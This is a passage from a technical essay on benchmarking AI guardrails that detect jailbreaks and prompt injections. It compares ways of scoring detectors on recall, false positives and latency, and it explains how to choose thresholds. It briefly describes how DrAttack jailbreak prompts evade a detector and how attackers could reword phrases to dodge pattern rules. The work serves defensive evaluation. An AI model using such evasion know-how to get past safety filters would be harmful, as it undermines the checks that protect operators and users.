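If the exponent α could exceed 1, operators could raise the weight of recall as well as lower it. But choosing a value is difficult, because α has no direct meaning in missed attacks or milliseconds. The value needed also depends heavily on the measurements. With the latencies in the published ranking, HistGradientBoosting takes first place at an α of about 1.6, but with the preprint's second set it needs an α above 40 to overtake LightGBM.

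A higher α does not correct for false positives and can make their effect worse. At the listed latency of 0.21 seconds, Lakera Guard's lead over PIGuard on prompt injection grows from 4 percent at α = 1 to 12 percent at α = 3. The rule that blocks everything keeps its score of 727, because its recall is 1 and any power of 1 is 1.

An operator could apply all four repairs, but would then have to choose an FPR, a reference latency, a percentile and an exponent. A developer who made these choices after seeing the results could probably find a combination that ranks their own product first.

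### Requirements for a combined measure

Waibl and colleagues reject combined scores because a single number does not show which guardrail suits a given latency budget. A combined measure would need to meet the requirements below to overcome this objection and avoid the failures above.

- The score falls as false positives rise, and it reflects how many there would be at the base rate the operator expects. Rules that block everything, nothing or a random share of requests rank at the bottom, however fast they are.
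- Developers choose the threshold and any other settings on separate data before they see the test results.
- All detectors in the ranking screen the same texts, and the tester measures their latency in the same way. Scores copied from other papers stay out of the ranking.
- The latency term is the delay the user experiences at the expected level of traffic. The formula still works when that delay is zero, and a detector earns nothing for saving time that nobody spends waiting.
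- If the application has a latency limit, a detector that exceeds it too often is excluded, whatever its recall. The operator states in advance what "too often" means, for example 1 percent of requests.
- The ranking is the same in seconds and milliseconds. Any reference latency comes from the application.
- Readers can see how many missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests a given saving in time offsets, and an operator can change this exchange rate in either direction.
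- Recall, FPR and latency appear next to the score, with a margin of error. In the published ranking, logistic regression leads HistGradientBoosting by 0.12 points. If the test included 3,114 harmful prompts, as the recall figures suggest, sampling error in recall alone gives the score of logistic regression a margin of about 0.14 points either way.

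## Other ways to rank detectors on detection and speed

Some alternatives to the Reflex Efficiency Score (RES) produce a single number, while others shorten the list of candidates and leave the final choice to the operator. Most of the examples below use results from BELLS-O, so the reader can compare the methods on the same detectors.

### CircleGuardBench's integral score

White Circle's *CircleGuardBench* tests guard models on 17 categories of harm, from financial fraud to weapon-building, with both plain harmful questions and jailbroken versions of them. It also includes harmless queries to measure false positives. Its "integral score" multiplies accuracy by a time factor. The formula below is a reconstruction from White Circle's description. It assumes that errors lower the score in proportion and that the time factor falls in a straight line:

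integral score = (product of the F1 scores) × (1 − *e*) × *t*

*t* = 1 − 0.3 × *n*

The error ratio *e* accounts for moderation errors during the evaluation. The normalised time *n* is 0 for the fastest detector and 1 for the slowest acceptable one. A perfect detector with *n* = 1 therefore scores 0.7.

Unlike RES, this formula limits how much speed can raise a detector's score. The fastest possible detector scores at most 43 percent higher than an equally accurate one at the slow end (1 / 0.7 = 1.43). A rule that blocks everything therefore cannot win on speed alone. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, its F1 is 0.67, and the product of three such scores is 0.30. A detector with three F1 scores of 0.9 gets 0.51 even if it is as slow as the limit allows.

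White Circle wants a fast model with an accuracy of 0.95 to be able to beat a slower model with perfect accuracy. The number of F1 scores in the product determines how much slower the perfect model has to be. With one F1 score, the fast model wins once the perfect model uses more than 17 percent of the acceptable time range. With three, the fast model's product is 0.86, and the perfect model can use up to 48 percent of the range before it loses. With ten, the product is 0.60, and the fast model loses even to a perfect model at the limit of the range. A benchmark developer who adds a test category therefore also reduces the weight of speed, perhaps unintentionally.

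The time limit also affects the order. Suppose one detector has an F1 of 0.90 at 100 ms, another has 0.95 at 500 ms, and *n* is the latency divided by the limit. With a limit of one second, the faster detector leads by 0.87 to 0.81. With a limit of five seconds, the more accurate one leads by 0.92 to 0.89. Comparisons of optimisation software have had a similar problem. *The confined primal integral* (Berthold and Csizmadia, 2020) presents a measure of speed and solution quality that gives most weight to the early part of a run, so that choosing an arbitrarily large time limit cannot reverse the order of two programs.

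The limit also doesn't work as a deadline, because a detector that exceeds it keeps 70 percent of its accuracy score whether it takes a little too long or a full minute.

F1 includes false positives, but their weight depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test. The two detectors compared earlier both have 94.7 percent recall, but their false-positive rates (FPRs) are 5.4 percent and 0.05 percent. On a balanced test, their F1 scores are 0.947 and 0.973, respectively. With a one-second limit, the detector with the higher FPR can make up this difference by being about 90 ms faster, even though it would wrongly block about 53,900 requests a day instead of 500.

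White Circle has a commercial interest in the ranking. It markets real-time filters for AI products, and it released the leaderboard together with two guard models of its own, which it says outperform ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics. The company also chose the test categories, the time limit and the 0.7 in a formula that ranks its own models, though its commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong.

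### HiveTrace's harmonic mean

HiveTrace's *Methodology*, which sets out the scoring rules of another guardrail leaderboard, has a better way to combine the two kinds of error. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of recall and specificity (1 − FPR):

dataset score = 2 × recall × (1 − FPR) / (recall + 1 − FPR)

Unlike F1, this score does not change with the share of harmful items in the test. A rule that blocks everything scores 0, as does one that allows everything. A rule that blocks at random gets at most 0.5.

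The last column of the table below shows the formula applied to the average jailbreak results of the six detectors compared earlier. Values marked "about" are midpoints of published intervals.

| Guardrail | Recall (%) | FPR (%) | Mean latency (s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 15.9 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 7.6 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | about 52 | about 31 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
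| LLM Guard | about 63 | about 50 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| PIGuard | 72.7 | 58.5 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3 | 81.9 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

This score ranks the two general models first, whereas RES ranks them last and LLM Guard first. This score also shows that LLM Guard is only slightly better than random guessing.

HiveTrace then combines the dataset scores in two steps. Within a group of related datasets, such as jailbreak tests, it takes the harmonic mean again, so good results on easy sets don't make up for a failure on another. Scores of 0.95 and 0.50 give a group score of 0.66, while the ordinary average would be 0.73. Across groups it takes the geometric mean, which also penalises imbalance. Penalising imbalance makes sense if an attacker can pick whichever kind of attack works best, but it also means that a noisy result on one small dataset can pull down the whole score. HiveTrace doesn't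 publish sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it warns that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

The dataset score gives recall and specificity nearly equal weight, which doesn't suit traffic where attacks are rare. A detector with 95 percent recall and an FPR of 5 percent scores 0.950, and one with 99 percent recall and an FPR of 9 percent scores 0.948. At one million requests a day with 0.1 percent attacks, the second detector would catch 40 more attacks but wrongly block about 40,000 more harmless requests.

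The formula also has no latency term. Replacing recall in RES with the formula's score would stop the rule that blocks everything from winning, but LLM Guard would still beat GPT-5.2 by 12.7 to 8.5. A coin toss that took 0.1 ms would score about 364. RES therefore needs a better latency term as well as a better accuracy term.

### The Pareto frontier

A tester can also keep the measures separate and remove only the detectors that another detector dominates. One detector dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining detectors form the Pareto frontier.

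On the content-moderation prompts in BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B dominates the general model gpt-oss-120b, with higher recall (94.9 versus 93.5 percent), a lower FPR (0 versus 0.3 percent) and lower latency (190 versus 720 ms). Any score that rises with recall and falls with FPR and latency will therefore rank Qwen3Guard higher, however it weights the three.

This agreement covers only the measures that the testers include. gpt-oss-120b costs about half as much as Qwen3Guard per single request, so it returns to the frontier if cost is included. Batching makes Qwen3Guard far cheaper but makes each user wait longer. A tester who combined its batched cost with its single-request latency would describe a set-up that nobody can run. The recall difference between the two detectors is also within the margin of error, so Qwen3Guard might no longer dominate on a new sample of prompts.

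For most pairs, neither detector dominates. If the six detectors in the table above are the only candidates, all of them are on the frontier. Lakera Guard has the highest recall, GPT-5-mini the lowest FPR and LLM Guard the lowest latency. No other detector matches GPT-5.2 or Prompt Guard 2 on all three measures. PIGuard is on the frontier because the faster detectors have lower recall, and those with higher recall are slower or have a higher FPR. Adding measures usually leaves fewer pairs in which one detector dominates, because a weak detector may be best on one of the new measures.

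Useless detectors can also stay on the frontier. No detector can dominate an instant rule that blocks everything, because no other detector has 100 percent recall at that speed. Waibl and colleagues therefore distinguish a "deployable frontier", the part of the frontier whose trade-offs would hold up at scale. Lakera Guard's FPR keeps it off the deployable frontier for jailbreaks. However, deciding what holds up at scale requires a standard for acceptable errors, which the Pareto method does not supply.

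The jailbreak results also illustrate the objection that Waibl and colleagues raise against composite scores such as CircleGuardBench's. GPT-5.2 has an RES of 8.8 and GPT-5-mini 8.2, but an operator with a budget of one second cannot see from these values that GPT-5.2 takes longer than that on average.

### Limits on errors and delay

An operator with a definite budget can write it down as a rule:

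choose the detector with the highest recall, provided that FPR ≤ *f*ₘₐₓ and P95 latency ≤ *L*ₘₐₓ

Waibl and colleagues similarly describe the choice as a constrained optimisation over recall, FPR, latency and cost. They expect the choice to differ between fast agent loops, high-volume prompt screening and overnight batch jobs. The table shows how the choice among the six detectors changes with the limits. BELLS-O reports mean latency, so the example uses the mean instead of P95.

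| Highest FPR allowed (%) | Longest mean latency allowed (s) | Choice | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | GPT-5.2 | 90.5 |
| 20 | 1.0 | GPT-5-mini | 81.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | GPT-5-mini | 81.5 |
| 35 | 0.3 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | about 52 |
| 20 | 0.3 | none | – |

These ceilings are high because the harmless test prompts are wrapped like attacks. An operator would set a much lower one for ordinary traffic. Using mean latency also makes the slower detectors look more likely to meet a time limit than they are. In the eBay test described earlier, P95 was at least 1.6 times the mean. If the same held for GPT-5-mini, its P95 would be about 1.5 seconds, which would fail a one-second limit.

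The last row is useful because it shows that no detector on the list meets the requirements, whereas a composite score always ranks one first. The rule above can still lead to a poor choice, since the best detector within the limits may miss most attacks. In the eBay test, the highest recall at an FPR of 1 percent was 12.5 percent. Setting a minimum recall as a third limit prevents this.

Hard limits exaggerate small differences. A detector with an FPR of 1.01 percent fails a 1 percent ceiling even if its detection rate is ten percentage points higher than that of any detector that passes. Measurement error makes this worse. On a test with 300 harmless prompts, a detector meets a 1 percent ceiling if it wrongly flags at most three. A detector whose true FPR is exactly 1 percent would fail this test about 35 percent of the time, and one whose true FPR is 2 percent would pass it about 15 percent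 of the time.

A cautious operator can instead compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the ceiling, but this takes a lot of data. With 95 percent confidence intervals like those in BELLS-O, a detector would have to allow about 3,800 harmless prompts without a mistake before the upper end of its FPR interval fell below 0.1 percent.

Conversely, an operator can fix the required accuracy and rank the detectors that reach it by speed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) ranks methods of training neural networks this way. Each method has to reach a set target on each of several tasks, and its score depends on how long it takes relative to the fastest method. If *ρ*(*τ*) is the share of tasks on which a method takes at most *τ* times as long as the fastest, the score is the average of *ρ*(*τ*) for *τ* between 1 and 4. A method that is fastest on half the tasks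 and takes twice as long as the fastest on the other half scores 0.83.

A method that takes more than four times as long as the fastest gets no credit for that task. The benchmark paper calls this bound "somewhat arbitrary", but says most reasonable values should produce similar rankings at the top. For guardrails, a relative bound would be a mistake. If the fastest detector took 1 ms, one that took 5 ms would get no credit, although no user could notice the difference.

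### Expected cost per request

Limits do not tell an operator how to choose between two acceptable detectors when one catches more attacks and the other blocks fewer harmless requests. For this the operator needs to put a price on each kind of harm. With base rate *b*, recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and an average added delay of *d* seconds:

expected cost per request = *b* × (1 − *r*) × *M* + (1 − *b*) × *f* × *B* + *d* × *W*

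Here *M* is the cost of a missed attack, *B* the cost of a false block, and *W* the cost of making a user wait one second. The operator can add the cost of running the detector as a fourth term. The detector with the lowest total is the best choice given those costs.

The earlier comparison of Lakera Guard (95.6 percent recall, 14.4 percent FPR) with PIGuard (92.1 and 0.3 percent) on prompt injection makes a good test case, since neither dominates the other. Their listed latencies are equal, so the delay term cancels out at first. With one attack per 1,000 requests, one million requests would lead to these errors:

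| | Missed attacks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 44 | 143,856 |
| PIGuard | 79 | 2,997 |
| Difference | 35 | 140,859 |

Dividing the two differences gives about 4,025 false blocks for each extra attack that Lakera Guard catches. Lakera Guard is therefore the better choice only if a missed attack costs more than about 4,000 false blocks. The general formula for this break-even point is:

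*M* / *B* = ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (difference in FPR / difference in recall)

The break-even point depends strongly on the base rate. It is about 400 false blocks per missed attack if 1 percent of requests are attacks, and about 40,000 if 0.01 percent are.

The same calculation can include having no guardrail at all, which misses all 1,000 attacks and blocks nothing, and blocking every request, which misses no attacks but blocks all 999,000 harmless requests. Leaving out the cost of delay, the cheapest of the four options is:

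| Cost of a missed attack, in false blocks | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about 3 | No guardrail |
| About 3 to 4,000 | PIGuard |
| About 4,000 to 19,400 | Lakera Guard |
| Above about 19,400 | Block every request |

The last row helps check whether the weights given to misses and false blocks are reasonable. An operator who counts a missed attack as being as bad as 50,000 false blocks should, by their own figures, shut the service down unless they can find a better detector. If they don't want to do that, they probably gave misses too much weight or left out some of the harm of blocking people.

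PIGuard is the better choice over a wide range of prices, but the break-even point of 4,000 is only a rough figure, because Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference in recall between the two detectors. If the detectors have the same recall, Lakera Guard never becomes the better choice, however expensive a miss is. If the true difference is seven points instead of 3.5, the break-even point falls to about 2,000. An operator should therefore repeat the calculation with the upper and lower ends of the measured ranges.

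Delay has a smaller effect here. PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds per request on the injection data. Suppose that Lakera Guard took 0.21 seconds, that users wait for the full check, and that ten seconds of waiting are as bad as one false block. The extra 0.18 seconds would then raise the break-even point from about 4,000 to about 4,500. If the check ran alongside the main model and finished first, neither detector would add delay, and the break-even point would stay at about 4,000.

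Waibl and colleagues describe a hypothetical choice in which delay and running costs matter much more. One detector catches 95 percent of attacks at a dollar and three seconds per call, and the other catches 90 percent at a tenth of a cent and 100 ms. With the same traffic and equal FPRs, the first would catch 50 more attacks per million requests. It would also cost $999,000 more to run and, if users had to wait for the whole check, add 806 hours to their total waiting time. Each additional attack caught would therefore cost about $20,000 and add about 16 hours of waiting. That could be reasonable if the attacks could empty a company's bank account, but it would be absurd for a filter against insults.

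Nobody knows these prices. A company may be able to estimate the cost of a false block from the number of users who complain or leave, but it has little basis for pricing a leaked database or a user who gets instructions for self-harm. The other methods don't avoid this problem, because anyone who picks PIGuard over Lakera Guard has implicitly decided that a missed attack costs less than about 4,000 false blocks. The formula makes this decision explicit, and an operator can often judge whether a miss costs more or less than 4,000 false blocks without knowing its exact cost.

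A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes constant prices for delay and for misses. An extra 10 ms probably costs nothing, but an extra ten seconds may drive the customer away. Some misses are also far worse than others, though an operator can handle this by giving each type of attack its own base rate, recall and price.

The harm done by a false alarm also changes when flagged cases go to human reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studies guards that decide which of an agent's actions a person should review. When Claude Haiku scored the actions, the setting that minimised loss sent every action to a person. But when reviewers had limited capacity and got tired, the setting that let the least danger through sent fewer than all of the actions, at each of three capacities. Each extra false alarm then takes reviewers' attention away from real attacks, so it does more harm as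 the number of alarms rises.

### Lessons from other fields

Researchers who look for early signs of depression in social-media posts also score detection and speed together. Their systems read a person's posts in order and decide at some point whether the person is at risk. A later decision can use more evidence but leaves less time to help.

One of their measures, the Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE), works much like expected cost. As *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets it out, each person adds one of these costs, and a lower total is better:

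- A false alarm costs 0.129 in the test that the paper describes, which is roughly the share of people in the test who were depressed.
- A miss costs 1.
- A correct alarm after *k* posts costs 1 − 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k* − *o*)), where *o* is a deadline that the tester chooses.
- A correct decision not to raise an alarm costs nothing.

With these weights, one miss counts about as much as eight false alarms. The penalty for delay rises steeply around the deadline. With a deadline of five posts, the penalty is 0.12 for an alarm after three posts, 0.50 after five, and 0.88 after seven. With a deadline of 50 posts, all three penalties are practically zero.

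*Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018) identifies a problem with counting posts in this way. In the test it used, systems had to read at least 10 percent of a person's messages before deciding. For someone with 200 messages, the earliest possible alarm came after 20. A five-post deadline counts that alarm as a miss even if it was right. The paper instead proposes measuring delay as a percentage of the person's messages. For guardrails too, the scale for delay should come from the application, which also supports the earlier case for a reference latency.

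*Measuring the Latency of Depression Detection in Social Media* (Sadeque, Xu and Bethard, 2018) proposed a smoother measure, latency-weighted F1. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor, which is 1 minus a penalty for the median number of posts the system reads before a correct alarm. The penalty rises more slowly than in ERDE and reaches 0.5 at the median number of posts per person in the dataset. A system with an F1 of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below one with an F1 of 0.60 that decides almost at once.

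The two measures can rank the same systems differently. *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (2023) reports that in one task of the MentalRiskES 2023 competition, a system from the team CIMAT-NLP-GTO had the highest latency-weighted F1, 0.863 against 0.792 for a baseline model, but the baseline had the best ERDE with a five-post deadline. The winner therefore depended on how the measure penalised delay, as it does for guardrails.

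Guardrail tests should also count delay on harmless requests, which these measures leave out. Latency-weighted F1 counts delay only for correct alarms, as *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) explains. ERDE ignores delay for people who are not at risk because, according to *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020), the time of the decision isn't relevant for them. With a guardrail, harmless users wait too, and if attacks are 0.1 percent of traffic, harmless requests are the other 99.9 percent. Counting delay only on attacks would mislead an operator about ThinkGuard, which took 0.5 seconds on attacks and 3.7 seconds on legitimate requests in one of the earlier tests.

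Computer vision researchers introduced another approach, called streaming accuracy, in 2020 for systems that have to react to a moving scene. At each moment, the tester compares the system's latest output with the scene as it is now. If a car's camera system correctly locates a pedestrian but takes 200 ms, the tester compares its answer with where the pedestrian is by then. Delay therefore lowers the measured accuracy, and nobody has to choose an exchange rate between speed and accuracy.

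This does not work for an ordinary input check, because the prompt stays the same while the guardrail checks it. It fits better when an operator shows the main model's answer immediately and removes it if the guardrail flags it. At 50 tokens per second, a final check that takes 0.13 seconds lets the user see about 6 more tokens before the text disappears, and one that takes 1.12 seconds lets them see 56. The operator could measure how much harmful text reaches the screen, which covers both missed attacks and slow verdicts, but would still have to count false blocks separately.

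Psychologists face a similar problem when people do a task faster but make more mistakes. Their inverse efficiency score divides the mean response time by the share of correct answers, so it resembles an inverted RES without the logarithm. A person who takes 500 ms and gets 95 percent right scores 526, and one who takes 450 ms and gets 85 percent right scores 529. The scores are nearly equal, although the second person makes three times as many errors. Critics advise using the score only when errors are rare and the slower condition is also less accurate. Guardrail comparisons often fail both requirements, because many detectors miss a large share of attacks and the difficult choices arise when the slower detector is more accurate.

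### How the methods compare

The table covers five of the eight earlier requirements for a combined measure. The other three are to set thresholds on separate data, test and time all detectors in the same way, and print the separate results with their margins of error. No formula can meet these three because they concern the test and its report.

Expected cost comes closest to meeting them, but a low average cost can hide a detector that is too slow for a strict deadline. An operator with such a deadline should first remove the detectors that exceed it too often, then rank the rest by expected cost. If the prices are too uncertain to rank them, the operator can calculate the break-even point for each remaining pair and decide which side of it the application is on.

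| Method | Counts false positives at the expected base rate | Works when added delay is zero | Enforces a latency limit | Same order in seconds and milliseconds | Visible, adjustable exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RES | No | No | No | No | No |
| CircleGuardBench | Partly: uses the test's mix | Yes | No: a slow detector loses at most 30 percent | Yes | Partly: the 0.7 is adjustable |
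| HiveTrace | Partly: ignores the base rate | No latency term | No | No latency term | No |
| Pareto frontier | No: keeps a rule that blocks everything | Yes | No | Yes | None: the operator decides |
| Limits | Partly: the operator must derive the ceiling from the base rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: adjustable limits, but no exchange rate within them |
| Expected cost | Yes | Yes | Only with a separate limit | Yes | Yes |

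## Choosing a threshold for speed or for high recall

A detector that runs once per item and returns a score is equally fast at every threshold, because it computes the score before comparing it with the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false positives. An operator who will accept a longer delay for higher recall has to use a larger model, let the model reason for longer, or add a second stage.

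Ahmed and colleagues recommend Reflex-Guard with LightGBM for uses that need maximum speed, such as voice assistants, and with HistGradientBoosting for uses that need maximum recall, such as healthcare. In their tests, the two versions differ by only 7 ms of component time and 0.13 points of recall. Lowering HistGradientBoosting's threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 raises its recall by 2.8 points, about 20 times the difference between the two versions, without adding delay. How far to lower the threshold depends on how many more false positives result.

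### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Suppose that a detector's scores are calibrated, which means that 20 percent of the items with a score of 0.2 are harmful, 70 percent of those with a score of 0.7, and so on. As in the expected-cost formula, *B* is the cost of a false block and *M* the cost of a missed attack. For an item with score *p*:

- Blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *B* on average, because the item is harmless with probability 1 − *p*.
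- Allowing it costs *p* × *M* on average.

Blocking is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *B*. Solving for *p* gives the rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out for decisions of this kind:

threshold = *B* / (*B* + *M*)

The threshold is 0.5 if a miss is as bad as one false block, 0.25 if it is as bad as three, and 0.01 if it is as bad as 99. The delay does not affect the threshold, because the user has already waited for the score.

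Scores are calibrated only for a particular mix of traffic. Ahmed and colleagues describe training Reflex-Guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so even a well-calibrated score of 0.25 would mean that a quarter of such prompts are harmful in a balanced set. When only 0.1 percent of requests are attacks, the odds that any given item is an attack are 999 times lower. Odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 2,997, so only about one in 3,000 requests with that score is an attack. For a detector trained on balanced data and used at base rate *b*, the rule becomes:

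threshold = *B* × (1 − *b*) / (*B* × (1 − *b*) + *M* × *b*)

An operator who considers a miss three times as bad as a false block should therefore set the threshold at 0.997, not 0.25. At this base rate, 0.25 is right only if a miss is about 3,000 times as bad as a false block.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rate and the harm from each kind of error affect the decision only through the ratio (*M* × *b*) / (*B* × (1 − *b*)). If attacks are half as common as the operator assumed but twice as harmful, the threshold hardly changes.

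Few detectors have scores accurate enough to distinguish 0.997 from 0.99. An operator can avoid this problem by measuring recall and FPR at several thresholds and choosing the one with the lowest expected loss. This works even if the scores aren't calibrated, as long as the detector ranks items well.

### Why the best F1 is a poor guide

Ahmed and colleagues, like many other developers, instead choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on test data. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when a detector's scores are calibrated, this threshold is half the best F1 the detector can reach, so it is never higher than 0.5. The threshold does not depend on how harmful false positives and false negatives are.

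The theorem closely fits the results for Gate AI, a commercial detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a preprint from the product's maker, reports a best F1 of 98.7 percent at a threshold of 0.5, close to the theorem's value of 0.494, which is half the best F1.

For a detector with a best F1 of 0.955, like Reflex-Guard's, the theorem gives a threshold of about 0.48. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, this threshold minimises total harm only if one miss does as much harm as about 1,100 false blocks. Some operators may weigh the errors that way, but maximising F1 applies that weighting whether or not they agree with it. The result is worse with a useless detector. If every item in a balanced test gets a score of 0.5, blocking everything maximises F1.

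F1 also changes so little near its peak that it barely determines the threshold. Goehausen and Sousa repeated their threshold selection on five splits of the data and got 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5 and 98.7 percent. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.20 implies a cost per miss more than seven times as high as a threshold of 0.65 does.

On unfamiliar data, the threshold with the best F1 can be far from the default. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a classifier of malicious prompts on datasets it had not been trained on. F1 was highest, at 0.848, with a threshold of 0.01, and was 0.793 at the default of 0.5. If the scores had been calibrated, the best threshold would have been about 0.42, so the classifier was giving many unfamiliar attacks very low scores.

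Some evaluation tools now make the choice of threshold more visible. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and the best F1 possible at any threshold as different measures and does not rank them together. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* reports precision at several levels of recall. This is closer to what an operator needs, but the operator still has to recalculate precision for the base rate in live use.

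### Detectors that return only a verdict

An operator can often set a threshold for a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" by computing a score from the probabilities behind the answer. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) used these probabilities to evaluate a version of Llama Guard 3 trained further on text from Taiwan. The score is the probability of the model's first token if that token is "unsafe", and 1 minus that probability if it is "safe". If the model answers "safe" with a probability of 0.93, the prompt scores 0.07, so a threshold of 0.05 would block it.

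Qwen3Guard has a simpler control. Its middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, so users can choose between two operating points. To create the label, the Qwen team trained a lenient and a strict model on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label to training texts on which the two models disagreed.

Neither strict nor loose mode is better on every test. In BELLS-O, strict mode raised recall on prompts by more than 12 points and produced no false positives. On the Taiwanese test by Chu and colleagues, strict mode gave a better F1 but tripled the false positive rate, to 3.9 percent. Of its 21 false positives, 18 concerned politics, such as a request for a neutral speech in the voice of Taiwan's president. In a comparison across languages in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 87.1 in loose mode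 and 78.9 in strict mode.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the same model an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, but it uses the score from whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each set. With one mode throughout, the average would be 86.2 in strict mode or 86.3 in loose mode. Both are below PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0, whereas the published average is three points above it. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing which benchmark the next request will resemble, so the fixed-mode averages are the relevant ones.

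Reasoning can push a detector's scores so close to 0 or 1 that adjusting the threshold has little effect. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes a model that rated a harmless prompt 9 percent likely to be unsafe before reasoning and 99 percent likely afterwards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8 percent of a reasoning guardrail's scores were practically 0 or 1. At an FPR of 1 percent, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that wrote only the label had well-spread scores, so an operator could still tune it. Longer reasoning may therefore improve the default verdict while making a low FPR harder to reach.

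Many commercial services return a verdict without probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether such a verdict is right. On unfamiliar datasets, the second model ranked verdicts well by reliability, but even in the best pairing its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 points on average. Its estimates could help select verdicts for review, but they are too inaccurate for the cost rule.

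### Reflex-Guard's threshold tests

Ahmed and colleagues lowered Reflex-Guard's threshold step by step, mainly to catch the 60 DrAttack prompts that it had missed at the default.

| Threshold | DrAttack recall (%) | General recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 0 | 95.9 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 96.5 |
| 0.06 | 33 | 97.0 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 97.6 |
| 0.04 | 75 | 98.1 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 98.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.2 |

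The text around this table contradicts it in several places.

Ahmed and colleagues write that most DrAttack scores lie between 0.019 and 0.023. Reflex-Guard blocks a prompt when its score is at or above the threshold, so a threshold of 0.03 would miss those prompts instead of catching all of them. The table implies scores between 0.03 and 0.07, with a mean near 0.05. The preprint also gives a mean of 0.05, so the range of 0.019 to 0.023 is probably wrong.

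The claim about false positives matters more. According to the preprint, the highest score among 2,000 harmless prompts was 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 would block none of them. But at the default threshold of 0.25, the same classifier has a precision of 0.952, so almost one in 20 blocked prompts is harmless and must have scored at least 0.25. Together with the published recall, this precision implies a false positive rate of about 5 to 6 percent. Lowering the threshold can't reduce that rate, so it must be at least as high at 0.03. The preprint gives no credible figure for the rate at 0.03, which an operator would need before using that threshold.

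The text also reports that general recall falls from 99.1 to 98.7 percent when the threshold drops to 0.03. But lowering the threshold cannot reduce recall on the same prompts, and the table shows it rising from 95.9 percent.

Even if the table is right, a threshold of 0.03 is fragile. Ahmed and colleagues chose it using the same 60 prompts they tested it on, and recall falls from 100 percent to zero as the threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.07. A new version of the attack that scored only 0.02 lower could go undetected almost half the time.

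### Different thresholds for different attacks

Ahmed and colleagues suggest applying the 0.03 threshold only to prompts that look like DrAttack. Their pattern rules would match phrases such as "As a researcher" or "For educational purposes", and all other prompts would keep the threshold of 0.25. They also describe a two-tier version that screens every prompt at 0.25 and then checks the suspicious ones again at 0.03. Both versions block the same prompts, and neither requires running the model again, because each prompt already has a score.

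The cost rule supports this idea if attacks are more common among prompts with such phrases. For the operator described earlier, a miss is as bad as 3,000 false blocks, and the right threshold is 0.25 when 0.1 percent of prompts are attacks. If 1 percent of the prompts with a research or educational framing are attacks, the right threshold for that group is about 0.03.

But the method depends on how well the pattern rules detect attacks. At a threshold of 0.25, Reflex-Guard catches no DrAttack prompts, so its recall on them can't exceed the share that the rules match. An attacker who knows the rules can avoid them by replacing "for educational purposes" with "for my class". Students and researchers who use the original phrase honestly face a much lower threshold than other users. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate prompts use similar wording, but they don't report how often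 the rules match attacks or harmless prompts.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 families of jailbreak on detectors that analyze a model's internal computations. Some of these detectors compare each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples. Changing the stored examples to improve recall on one family sometimes lowered recall on others. Some detectors also had a high AUROC for a family but caught few of its attacks at a low FPR. An operator should therefore measure recall for each family at the threshold the service will use.

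### How many harmless prompts a test needs

To set a threshold for a target FPR, an operator can score a sample of harmless prompts and sort the scores. For an FPR of 1 percent on 1,000 prompts, the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score, so that ten prompts exceed it.

Low targets need large samples. If a detector's true FPR is *f*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest FPR that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, which is roughly 3 / *n*. With 300 prompts, the bound is about 1 percent. (The earlier figure of 1.3 percent comes from a two-sided interval, which is wider.) The second detector in the million-request example had an FPR of 0.05 percent, and showing a rate that low takes about 6,000 harmless prompts without a mistake. Any false positive raises the number:

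| False positives in the test | Prompts needed to show an FPR below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 9,500 |
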